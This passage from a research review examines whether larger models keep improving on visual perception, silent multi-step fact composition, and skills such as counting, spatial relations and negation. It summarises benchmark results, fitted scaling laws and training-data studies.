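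Mixture of experts doesn't explain every such result. Saxena and colleagues counted 375 cases of inverse scaling, and 193 of them were between two ordinary (dense) models. They also note that in Alibaba's own tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 69.1% on the perception benchmark BLINK, while the dense 32-billion-parameter version scored 67.3%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared perception and reasoning on the same pictures in *Visual Room 2.0*. They collected 350 illustrated Reddit posts and wrote six questions about each. Three test perception, such as naming a colour, finding an object or describing the scene. The other three test what they call cognition, such as recognising sarcasm, working out an intention or explaining a cause. Accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on perception and from 0.65 to 0.75 on cognition between the 2-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter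 versions of Qwen3-VL.

The contrast is smaller than it seems because perception had less room to improve. The error on perception fell by a fifth, from 20% to 16%, while the error on cognition fell by just over a quarter, from 35% to 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten other models in the study, averaged 85% on perception, so the largest Qwen3-VL may have been close to the highest score possible on the test. The study gives no human score for comparison.

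The scoring method could also have lowered the perception scores. A program compared each scene description with a reference text and accepted it only if the similarity exceeded 0.75, so a correct description could fail if it mentioned different details. Across the ten models, average accuracy was 69% on these descriptions and above 82% on the other two kinds of perception question.

To build *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) degraded 100 photographs in 27 ways, such as blurring or compressing them, at five levels of severity. Models had to pick the right combination of distortion and severity from four options. Larger models were not reliably better. InternVL3.5 did worse with 14 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and a Kimi-VL model with 3 billion active parameters matched the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5.

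The best model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, scored 61.9%. Three people with experience in imaging averaged only 60.2% on a sample of the questions, and 65.7% by majority vote, so if model scores levelled off at around 65%, the benchmark could simply be saturated. Goyal and colleagues nevertheless consider low-level perception a major weakness of current models.

### Separating model size from image detail

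In all these comparisons, a larger model may fail because the picture it receives lacks the necessary detail. Zhao and colleagues varied the two separately. They gave their 26 models four benchmarks of high-resolution images and resized each image to between 224 and 2,048 pixels along its longer edge, or 4,096 for one set. This gave 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size, to which they fitted

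error = e + A/N^a + B/R^b

The first two terms are the familiar scaling law with a floor, except that N counts only the parameters of the language part. The third, the image term, is the part of the error that more image detail removes, where R is the number of image tokens that reach the language part. Because the terms are added, enlarging the model does nothing to the image term. The fit for Qwen3-VL on HR-Bench, a test of small details in large photographs, shows what this can mean:

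| Language part (parameters) | Image tokens | Floor | Model term | Image term | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 billion | 1,135 | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.343 | 0.38 |
| 13.2 billion | 1,135 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.343 | 0.37 |
| unlimited | 1,135 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.343 | 0.34 |
| 6.6 billion | 2,270 | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.307 | 0.34 |

According to this fit, doubling the number of image tokens helps as much as an unlimited number of parameters would. Someone who tested ever larger models at the original image size would see the error level off at about 34% and might conclude that performance had reached its limit, even though the fitted minimum is only 0.1%.

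For three of the eight combinations of a Qwen series and a benchmark, the exponent a reached 10, the highest value the researchers allowed. An exponent that high makes the model term negligible for all but the smallest models, so the fitted error hardly depends on the size of the language part. Accuracy on these benchmarks did improve with image detail.

The result doesn't carry over to InternVL. These models cut an image into tiles, and the number of tiles depends mostly on the image's shape, so a larger image often doesn't produce more tokens. Enlarging images from 224 to 2,048 pixels left the number of tiles unchanged for 70.2% of questions. The image term is therefore poorly measured, and the exponent b reached its upper limit in nine of twelve fits.

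The formula's predictions were typically within about four percentage points of the measured error. When the researchers left out one model size and predicted its error from the others, the predictions were typically off by 4.5 points for mid-range sizes and 7.4 points for the smallest and largest. Forecasters mostly want to predict beyond the largest size, where the formula is likely to be even less reliable.

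### Floors for perception and reasoning

Zhao and colleagues compared perception with reasoning by fitting the formula to 40 combinations of model series and question type. The mean floor was 0.155 for reasoning and 0.073 for perception. But both medians were 0.001, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed, so the difference in means comes from a minority of fits with high floors.

Only five reasoning fits and five perception fits had a floor of at least 0.20, which is a third of the reasoning fits and a fifth of the perception fits. If two of those five reasoning fits had fallen below 0.20, the shares would have been equal. The mean floor was higher for reasoning in all five model series, but the difference ranged from 0.013 to 0.186.

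The estimate of any single floor is also very uncertain, since a floor and a slow decline can both fit the same few points. For Qwen3-VL on TreeBench, a benchmark of visual reasoning about small objects in crowded scenes, the fitted floor was an error rate of 0.40. When the researchers repeated the fit on random resamples of the images, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.001 and 0.52, or from almost no floor to one where the model gets about half the questions wrong.

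The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each question with the skill it requires and the kind of scene it shows. Skill accounted for 37% of the variation in fitted floors, and the kind of scene accounted for 8%. Most combinations that involved reading text or identifying objects had floors near zero, and none was above 0.18.

Reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images had the highest error floor, 0.780. This is about what guessing would produce, since a model that guesses gets 75% wrong with four options and 80% with five. The average floor for scene reasoning across all kinds of image was 0.228, so a general inability to reason about scenes doesn't explain why the aerial questions are so hard. A lack of similar images in training could explain it, but the study didn't test this.

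### Questions that stayed wrong

An average can have a floor near zero even if some questions never improve, so Zhao and colleagues also tracked each question across a model series, which they call a trajectory. Overall, 30.7% of trajectories averaged under 20% correct. The share was higher for reasoning (42.2%) than for perception (26.5%).

The smallest images, in which the relevant detail may be invisible, could explain only a few of these failures. Among the low-scoring trajectories with enough data for a closer look, 85.3% were still below 20% in the quarter of settings with the most compute, and only 6.6% reached 50%.

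Across this 30.7% of questions, the probability of the right answer rose by more than 0.05 in 32.1% of trajectories and fell by more than 0.05 in 27.8%. These opposite changes largely cancel out, so the tiny average rise does not mean that scale had no effect.

The researchers therefore looked for trajectories that remained low at high compute and whose probability of the right answer barely changed, either overall or near the top of the range. These made up 9.5% of the trajectories examined, or 8.2% after correcting for guessing. This is closer to the share of true plateaus, but it ranged from about 4% to 18% as the researchers varied the cutoffs. When they selected such trajectories using half the settings, about two thirds met the same criteria in the other half.

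Guessing also cannot explain the low scores. The researchers selected the low-scoring trajectories using half of the settings and measured accuracy on the other half, so bad luck in the first half would not have carried over. Accuracy was still only 7% to 9%. The questions had between two and eleven options, so guessing would earn at least 9.1% on average. The models were therefore repeatedly choosing particular wrong answers.

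The models may share a misconception, as in the bridge example, or the answer key may be wrong. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will score zero at every size, and a better model will score zero more consistently. About 18% of the questions had low accuracy in all five model series. Faulty keys would produce this pattern, but so would questions that are hard for every model. The simplest way to tell would be to have people answer these questions and see whether they agree with the key or with the models.

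### Is it perception or reasoning that stops improving?

Much of the contradiction comes from the words, since each study draws the line in a different place.

| Study | Counted as perception or low-level ability | Counted as reasoning or high-level ability | Improves less with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCognition | hidden objects, physics, other people's viewpoints | intentions, mechanisms, tools | low-level ability |
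| KidVis | line tracing, jigsaws, clocks, picture sudoku | not tested | perception (no comparison) |
| Visual Room 2.0 | colours, objects, scene descriptions | sarcasm, emotions, causes | perception |
| Zhao and colleagues | small details in large images | relations and events in the same images | reasoning (higher floors) |

CoreCognition classifies working out what someone standing elsewhere would see as a low-level ability, and KidVis classifies solving a picture sudoku as perception, though most people would call both reasoning. The cognition questions in Visual Room 2.0, by contrast, concern posts that come with text, so a model can often draw on what it knows about language and people. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that cognition scores hardly changed when they counted only the pictures on which a model had answered every perception question correctly, which suggests that better perception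 would not have helped much with sarcasm.

The studies agree better if we set their labels aside. Models recognise objects and read text well, or improve at it when they receive more image detail. Larger models also do better where general knowledge helps, as with tools, intentions and sarcasm. The weak results are mostly on tasks between these two kinds, with questions about how things are arranged, connected or hidden, which a model can answer only by working something out from the picture itself. This would explain why one group of researchers sees a limit on perception and another a limit on reasoning. However, it is an interpretation of four differently designed studies, none of which set out to test it.

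CoreCognition and Visual Room 2.0 measure how much accuracy rises over the model sizes tested, while Zhao and colleagues estimate the floor, which is the error that would remain at unlimited size. A perception task can improve slowly and still have no floor, especially if most of its error depends on image detail, so the small gain in Visual Room 2.0 is compatible with the low perception floors that Zhao and colleagues found.

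Written reasoning could also change the comparison. Zhao and colleagues told models to answer with a single letter, so their reasoning floors describe models that couldn't write out their steps, which probably put them at a disadvantage on questions that take several. There is direct evidence that reasoning at length doesn't help perception much. In Visual Room 2.0, the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL did slightly worse on perception on average, and in DistortBench the reasoning version did worse than the ordinary one in four of five pairs. Reasoning didn't help with cognition in Visual Room 2.0 either, so forecasters shouldn't assume that it would remove the high reasoning floors.

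### Limits of these comparisons

Almost all the models with known sizes are open models with at most 110 billion parameters, and most date from 2024 and 2025. Visual Room 2.0 covers a 16-fold range of parameter counts, and the KidVis results for InternVL3.5 cover less than a tenfold range. Performance on Word in Context stayed at chance over a much wider range of model sizes before the largest PaLM model improved, so flat results over these narrower ranges can't rule out improvement at larger sizes.

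Scores often differed more between developers than between model sizes. On KidVis, GPT-5 scored 67.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.5%, while no open model reached 40%. Vision-language models could therefore score above the plateau in the open families. These results don't show that size made the difference, because the developers of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro haven't disclosed how large the models are, and the two also differ from the open models in training data and methods.

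None of these studies enlarged only the vision part of a model, so their flat scores don't show whether a larger or differently trained vision part would help.

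## Combining known facts and steps

A language model can recall two facts separately and still fail a question that depends on both. Researchers have found this failure in several generations of models, and at first larger models seemed no less prone to it. The results depend heavily on whether a model must answer immediately, combining the facts internally, or can write out intermediate steps first.

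### The compositionality gap

To name the capital of the country where *Hamlet* takes place, a model has to connect the play to Denmark and Denmark to Copenhagen. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three small models on 20 such two-step questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single-step questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined ones. When the models got a combined question wrong, they typically gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark".

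The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only questions whose parts it answers correctly. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap was 40% (8 out of 20), and 30% with a different wording of the same questions.

A larger model can be more accurate than a smaller one and have the same gap. Suppose the smaller model recalls both facts for 40 of 100 combined questions and answers 24 of those 40 correctly, while the larger model recalls both facts for 80 and answers 48 of those correctly. The larger model's accuracy on the combined questions is twice as high, but each model fails 40% of the questions for which it recalls both facts.

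In 2022, Press and others tested the GPT-3 family on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Larger models knew more single facts but did not get proportionally better at combining them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that this gap between knowing facts and combining them persisted up to 175 billion parameters.

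The gap can stay flat even if larger models are somewhat better at combining facts, because each model is scored only on questions whose parts it answers correctly, and that set changes with the model. The facts that only a larger model gets right are probably more obscure and harder to combine, so the larger model is tested on harder questions. Scoring every model on the questions whose parts they all answer correctly would remove this problem.

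### Later measurements of the gap

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on newer models. They used four tasks with 100 questions each:

- give the opposite of an English word in Spanish
- add 100 to a number and double the result
- name the capital of the country that contains a given park
- give the birth year of a book's author

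Each prompt contained ten solved examples.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 49% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) | 41% | 31% |

The gap shrank with size, so it was not flat over the whole range. But the gains got smaller at each step, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 405-billion version, which was also instruction-tuned. If the gap fell as a power of the parameter count with no floor, halving it would take about 900 times as many parameters in Llama 3 and about 340 times as many in OLMo 2. These are crude estimates from two points each, but they show that a forecaster could expect little from size alone.

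The reasoning models had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation, although Khandelwal and Pavlick limited them to 2,000 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about o4-mini to show what caused the larger of the two improvements. These comparisons also don't measure silent composition, since a reasoning model can write down the author's name before looking for the birth year.

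### How much of the gap is unstable recall

A model that answers a factual question correctly once may get it wrong when the wording changes. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual measurement therefore mistakes some failures of recall for failures to combine facts. They built 390 questions, such as which of several events came first, from 79 facts about historical events. They counted a question only if the model consistently gave correct answers to paraphrased questions about every fact involved and answered each sub-question correctly.

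The stricter rule excluded 15% to 44% of the cases the usual rule would have counted, but the measured failure rate fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unstable recall therefore explains part of the gap in this test, but most of the failures remain. The researchers reviewed 251 of the remaining failures and found that 28% were problems of scoring or format rather than reasoning.

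The correction could matter more for comparisons between model sizes. If larger models recall facts more reliably, some of the fall from 72% to 39% in Llama 3 may reflect steadier recall rather than better combining of those facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick checked each part only once, so we can't separate the two effects using their figures.

Yu and colleagues also found large differences between models of similar size and similarly stable knowledge. On questions that combine two facts, Qwen3-8B failed 0 of 17 cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25 (12%), and DeepHermes-3, which learned to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning, failed 9 of 19 (47%). The samples are tiny, but the 47-point difference between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is hard to attribute to chance, and parameter count can't explain it.

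### Training models on controlled facts

Outsiders don't know which combinations of facts a commercial model saw in training. Karmim and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-step question might ask when someone's friend was born.

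The researchers divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group. The models learned single facts about everyone, in five paraphrases, but only people in the exposed group could also appear in text that combined facts. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so nobody in the held-out group appeared in the combined text even as someone else's friend or enemy. After this pretraining, the researchers trained the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested them on the remaining quarter and the held-out group.

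When pretraining included no text that combined facts, models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters got 93% to 94% of single facts right for the held-out group. All three scored about 1% on two-step and three-step questions, which is chance level.

The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text about the exposed group. They varied whether the text consisted of ordinary sentences or bare triples (subject, relation, object), and whether it named the person in the middle. The smallest model's results include:

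| Text added for the exposed group | Two-step accuracy, exposed group | Two-step accuracy, held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% |
| Combined facts in sentences, middle person named | 2% | 2% |
| Combined facts in sentences, middle person omitted | 54% | 1% |
| Combined facts as triples, middle person omitted | 71% | 1% |
| Combined facts in both formats, with and without the middle person | 76% | 1% |

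Performance on three-step questions stayed at chance for both groups under every condition. A model of similar size with the design of Meta's Llama 3 showed the same pattern.

Karmim and colleagues attribute the failures to pretraining exposure rather than capacity, because the same network that combined facts about exposed people failed on held-out people whose single facts it had also learned. They argue that adding parameters can't supply a training signal missing from the data. They suspect that even the successes come from associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

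The contrast between the groups is strong evidence that data matter. The evidence against capacity as the explanation is weaker, since the three model sizes span only a sixfold range and are all below a billion parameters. Ordinary training text also mentions related facts together, and the researchers leave open whether that could substitute for deliberate combinations.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

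In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside an eight-layer model trained on invented symbols. The model learned to combine facts that were never combined in training, but only if the fact needed for the second step had been used as a second step in other training examples. If that fact had appeared only on its own, the model kept failing however long it was trained.

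Suppose a model has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. When a question names Michelle, the lower layers can look up the year, and the upper layers only have to pass it on. When the question is about the birth year of Barack's wife, the lower layers must first identify her as Michelle. The upper layers must then look up the year, which learning the isolated fact did not train them to do. Zhang and colleagues removed this problem with a looped transformer, in which the upper and lower halves share parameters and the network runs twice. The second pass can then use the facts stored in the lower layers to look up the year.

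Changing the data can also work. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept the ordinary design and showed a similar model each single fact again, this time with a placeholder in front. The placeholder moved the fact to the position where the second step of a combined question would be. Accuracy on combinations of held-out facts rose from near zero to perfect. This required using the format for both groups of facts and still including combined examples for one group.

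This narrows Karmim and colleagues' conclusion, because they added text only about the exposed group. Venuto and Venuto changed how the held-out facts themselves appeared, which made combined examples about those facts unnecessary. But both experiments use small models and invented data, and the second has only 200 entities.

Whether larger models can combine facts also depends on how they learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes teaching invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on silent chains of two, three and four steps. They found that the data needed grew exponentially with the number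 of steps, while the number of layers needed grew linearly.

### Silent composition in leading models

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined anything, because the start and end of the chain may have appeared together in its training data. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the layers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the model gave a word's opposite in Spanish, the English opposite appeared first. They found no trace of the director's name when it gave the birth year of a film's director.

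In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose start and end might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined facts without writing out the middle answer in 80% of cases when that answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. The average score on this kind of test therefore depends on the mix of questions.

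*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) compares successive models on questions designed to be hard to answer by guessing or using memorised shortcuts. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
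| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Without written reasoning, all the models were at or near chance on questions with four steps. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it got 96.8% of all the questions right, including over 95% of those with four steps, so anyone who only wanted the answer could already usually get it that way.

Part of the score without written reasoning came from how the model was prompted. Listing the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. The numbers carry no information, but they give the model more positions to compute over. Greenblatt had to use a workaround to stop Gemini from reasoning, and put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated its score at a little under 10%.

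In January 2023 Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. His proposed test was whether a model could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each got this right in all 128 attempts, and Greenblatt judges the forecast wrong. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at a harder version, which asks for the name of an element, while Gemini got it right in 80% of attempts with the extra numbers.

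A larger jump came in September 2026. Subramani estimates in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that GPT-6 Astra can silently follow chains of about four or five steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one question, the model has to identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When Subramani replaced "Belgrade" with a description of it as a capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol zero. Astra's score fell to 20% when the question included further steps to identify the Danube through Einstein's birthplace.

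Subramani wrote only 24 questions, so the step counts are rough. A broader estimate supports the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task that Astra can do half the time without written reasoning at 8 minutes to an hour of human work, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team's earlier median forecast, using data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly everything in several tests, and excluding those tests lowers the estimate to 9.2 minutes.

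Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design is responsible for the gain. Zhang and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, since looping removed the same kind of failure in their small model. But according to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model rather than to looping. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, also points out that enlarging a model adds hidden computation before each token, as looping does. No published experiment separates these causes in Astra.

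### The argument for a structural limit

Writing out the steps avoids much of the difficulty of silent composition, but errors can still build up along a chain. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the strongest case that this limits transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They tested three tasks: multiplying multi-digit numbers, solving logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing any two that are adjacent.

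GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problem sizes covered by the training and failed on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it on fully written-out calculations, and when they kept training it long after its scores had stopped improving.

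Two findings suggest that the models had learned fragments rather than a procedure. They were right more often when the partial calculations they needed had appeared in training. When a model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, 82.3% of the time its written working contained at least one mistake.

The theoretical part of the argument concerns long chains. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step and c the chance that a chain which has gone wrong gets back to the correct result at the next step. If s(n) is the chance of being right after n steps, then

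s(n) = (1 − ε − c) × s(n − 1) + c

and s(n) approaches c/(c + ε) as the chain gets longer. Dziri and colleagues state this as an upper bound, with c as the largest possible chance of recovery. If c is close to zero, long chains almost always fail.

The result depends on that assumption. Dziri and colleagues treat recovery as luck, but a model that checks its work can find and correct mistakes. With ε at 1% and c at 9%, accuracy levels off at 90% no matter how long the chain is. For a task of fixed length, such as the 20-step task discussed earlier, a lower error rate per step is enough. The formula also applies to any fallible problem-solver, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show that transformers in particular have reached a limit. They also note that transformers can in principle express solutions to all three tasks.

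Later results are hard to reconcile with a low ceiling. On logic puzzles of the same kind in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the reasoning model o3-mini scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o. Models that prove open conjectures must reason correctly through far more steps than any multiplication in the 2023 tests required.

The weaker claim, that skill doesn't carry over to problems longer than those in training, has held up better. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions combining two, four or six facts, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Failures on six-fact questions fell from 78.9% to 27.9%, but failures on eight-fact questions fell only from 81.1% to 71.9%. Including eight-fact questions in the training reduced failures on them to 36.0%, with no change in model size.

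That model wrote only a few sentences before answering. Letting Qwen3-8B reason at length on the same benchmark corrected 23 of 32 failures on questions with four or more facts. But training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to copy written solutions to two-fact and four-fact questions slightly raised its failure rate on four-fact questions, from 69.8% to 76.9%.

### When scaling produces composition

Under some conditions, a network can learn to handle new combinations through scaling alone. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built families of artificial tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set. They trained simple networks on some of the combinations and tested the networks on the rest. Performance on the unseen combinations improved with both the number of training tasks and the size of the network. With 16 modules combined up to three at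 a time, the networks' predictions explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs.

They also proved that the number of neurons needed to approximate such a family grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations grows much faster. With many modules, a general solution therefore needs far fewer neurons than memorising every combination.

The training tasks still have to cover the modules well. A network can't learn a module that never appears, and it may fail if some modules appear only with each other. The held-out people in Karmim and colleagues' study are a more extreme case, since no text combined any facts about them. In vision, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount and diversity of training images separately, and found that success on new combinations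 depended on diversity rather than amount.

Whether performance improves with scale can also depend on how a model learns the task. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes 2022 experiments by Qiu and others on translating new kinds of sentences into formal commands. After ordinary fine-tuning, larger models did no better than smaller ones, or even did worse. Performance did improve with size when models learned from examples in the prompt, but the larger prompted models still did worse than the smaller fine-tuned ones.

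*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) allows a direct comparison of the effects of model size and training examples. Researchers trained Qwen3 models on tasks that apply two transformations in a row, such as scaling and cropping. They counted a new task as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded.

| Two-step training examples | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
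|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| 250 | 29.6% | 33.6% | 36.6% |

Without any two-step examples, the 8-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems. Larger models did better with both 100 and 250 examples, but the smallest model with 250 beat the largest with 100. The researchers trained the smallest and largest models only once at each setting, so the exact margin is uncertain. Still, adding 150 examples appears to have helped at least as much as using eight times as many parameters.

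## Counting, spatial relations and negation: what the training data leave out

A larger model will learn a skill only if something in its training requires it. Kamath and colleagues argue that web captions rarely require four skills: counting, judging spatial relations, understanding negation, and telling what comes before or after an event. They attribute this to reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out what seems obvious or unimportant. Someone who posts a photograph from a stadium writes "at the game today!" and doesn't mention that 37 people are standing behind a field. If this explanation is right, collecting more captions of the same kind will add little, and a forecaster should watch what kind of data developers collect rather than how much.

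### What captions mention

The argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. As a caption, "a cat and a dog" is usually enough. "A cat left of a dog" suggests that the position matters, and readers may not know whose left is meant. Counting six cats takes effort and adds little to "a group of cats", and people rarely mention what a picture doesn't contain.

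Kamath and colleagues tested this on LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images used to train OpenCLIP. They searched the captions for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. Many matches were irrelevant ("jeans under $25"), so they checked 100 matches for each skill by hand and reduced the totals accordingly.

| Skill | LAION captions with a keyword | Estimated true rate | OpenCLIP accuracy, five model sizes | Chance |
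|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.3% | 0.1% | 26.0–30.6% | 25% |
| Counting | 8.8% | 1.7% | 43.4–64.1% | 11.1% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% | 11.5–13.2% | 25% |
| Before and after | 0.9% | 0.2% | 52.0–59.0% | 50% |

These rates are rough estimates. Only about 19 of the 100 captions with numbers can have described a visible count, so sampling error alone allows a true rate between about 1.0% and 2.4%. The search also missed relations expressed in other words, including "on", which was left out because it mostly occurs in phrases such as "on sale". But *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) had already reported that common spatial prepositions appear in only 0.2% of LAION captions. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%, so spatial prepositions do seem to be rare.

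### OpenCLIP at different scales

To see whether scale makes up for this, Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, number of training captions (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and number of examples processed during training (3 to 34 billion).

Spatial and temporal scores did not improve with training compute. Counting improved, but on the fitted trend, matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more compute. Negation improved very slightly, and the error rate stayed near 87%. Because the models tend to ignore the word "not", better recognition of an object's attributes can lower their negation scores, as on NeQA.

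Adding captions translated from other languages did not help either. In the one model tested, counting accuracy fell from 43.4% to 23.3%, and negation accuracy rose only from 11.5% to 15.5%, still below chance.

These results fit the reporting-bias explanation, but rarity can't fully account for them. The number of examples grows with the dataset even if their share stays constant. If 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation, a dataset of 80 million captions contains about 80,000 such examples, and one of 2 billion contains 2 million. The larger models had 25 times as many different examples to learn from and still scored close to chance.

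The way CLIP models learn probably accounts for much of the rest. OpenCLIP is an older and simpler kind of model than the ones people now use to ask questions about pictures, and it can't write an answer. It converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for matching pairs and different for others. Recognising a dog and a table is usually enough to find the right caption among thousands, so ignoring "under" rarely causes a wrong match.

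Kamath, Hessel and Chang had already found that, at least for CLIP models, training on more captions with prepositions was not enough to solve the problem. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on 4 million LAION captions that contained prepositions, but its accuracy on their test of photographed household objects rose only from 31.0% to 33.1%, where guessing would score 25%. They then added a copy of each caption with the preposition reversed, so that the model would be penalized for ignoring the preposition. The model could not fit even this training data. It learned to narrow the options to the two versions of the right caption but not to choose between them, and two larger CLIP models failed in the same way.

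### Models that write answers

Models that generate text do much better on the same four tests:

| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 37.6% | 47.3% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0% | 87.8% | 49.0% | 85.0% |
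| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 92.3% | 42.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

The last four are closed models from 2024. They are several generations old but already nearly solved the spatial test. Their developers have not published the training data, so we can't tell whether they deliberately filled the gap in it. Negation was still the weakest skill for all four. GPT-4o scored below chance on it, while o1, which reasons before it answers, did far better.

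The open models complicate the explanation further. Kamath and colleagues estimate that 4.7% of the examples in LLaVA-1.5's training data describe a spatial relation, compared with 2.2% in Molmo's, yet Molmo did far better on the spatial test. One likely reason is that Molmo also learned from the coordinates of objects in pictures, which a keyword search can't find. LLaVA-1.5's spatial score was 24 points higher in the larger of its two sizes, so scale did help with one of the four skills in a model that generates text.

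### Asking people for what they leave out

If captions lack information because nobody asked for it, asking should help. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. The instructions from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, did not request counts, spatial relations, negations or temporal relations. They produced 23 captions with a count, 8 with a spatial relation, 2 with a negation and 2 with a temporal relation. Molmo's instructions, which request counts and positions, produced 43 counts and 21 spatial relations but only one temporal relation. When the researchers requested all four kinds of information, they got 39 counts, 14 spatial relations, 52 negations and 44 temporal relations.

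Longer captions did not fully fix these omissions. When the researchers collected another 50 captions with COCO's instructions and a minimum of 50 words, counts and spatial relations became about twice as common, but none of the captions contained a negation or a temporal relation. Captions written by AI models have a similar problem. LLaVA-1.5's training data include many captions that GPT-4 wrote, and about half of the number words in the data did not correspond to a real count in the picture.

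The researchers could not afford to collect a full training set with their own instructions, so they imitated one. They added 9,000 existing counting questions to LLaVA-1.5's usual fine-tuning data, which brought the share of examples involving counting to 39%, the same as in their captions. They then fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples from this mixture. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data.

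The gain of 3.7 points over the ordinary data is about 19 of the 507 test questions, so some of it could be chance. It is also small compared with the remaining gap to human accuracy of 100%. The annotation study is good evidence that people can supply the missing information, but the fine-tuning study only weakly supports the idea that supplying it closes the gap. The model had just one brief round of extra training, and adding the information from the start of training might have a larger effect.

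### What the rival explanations predict

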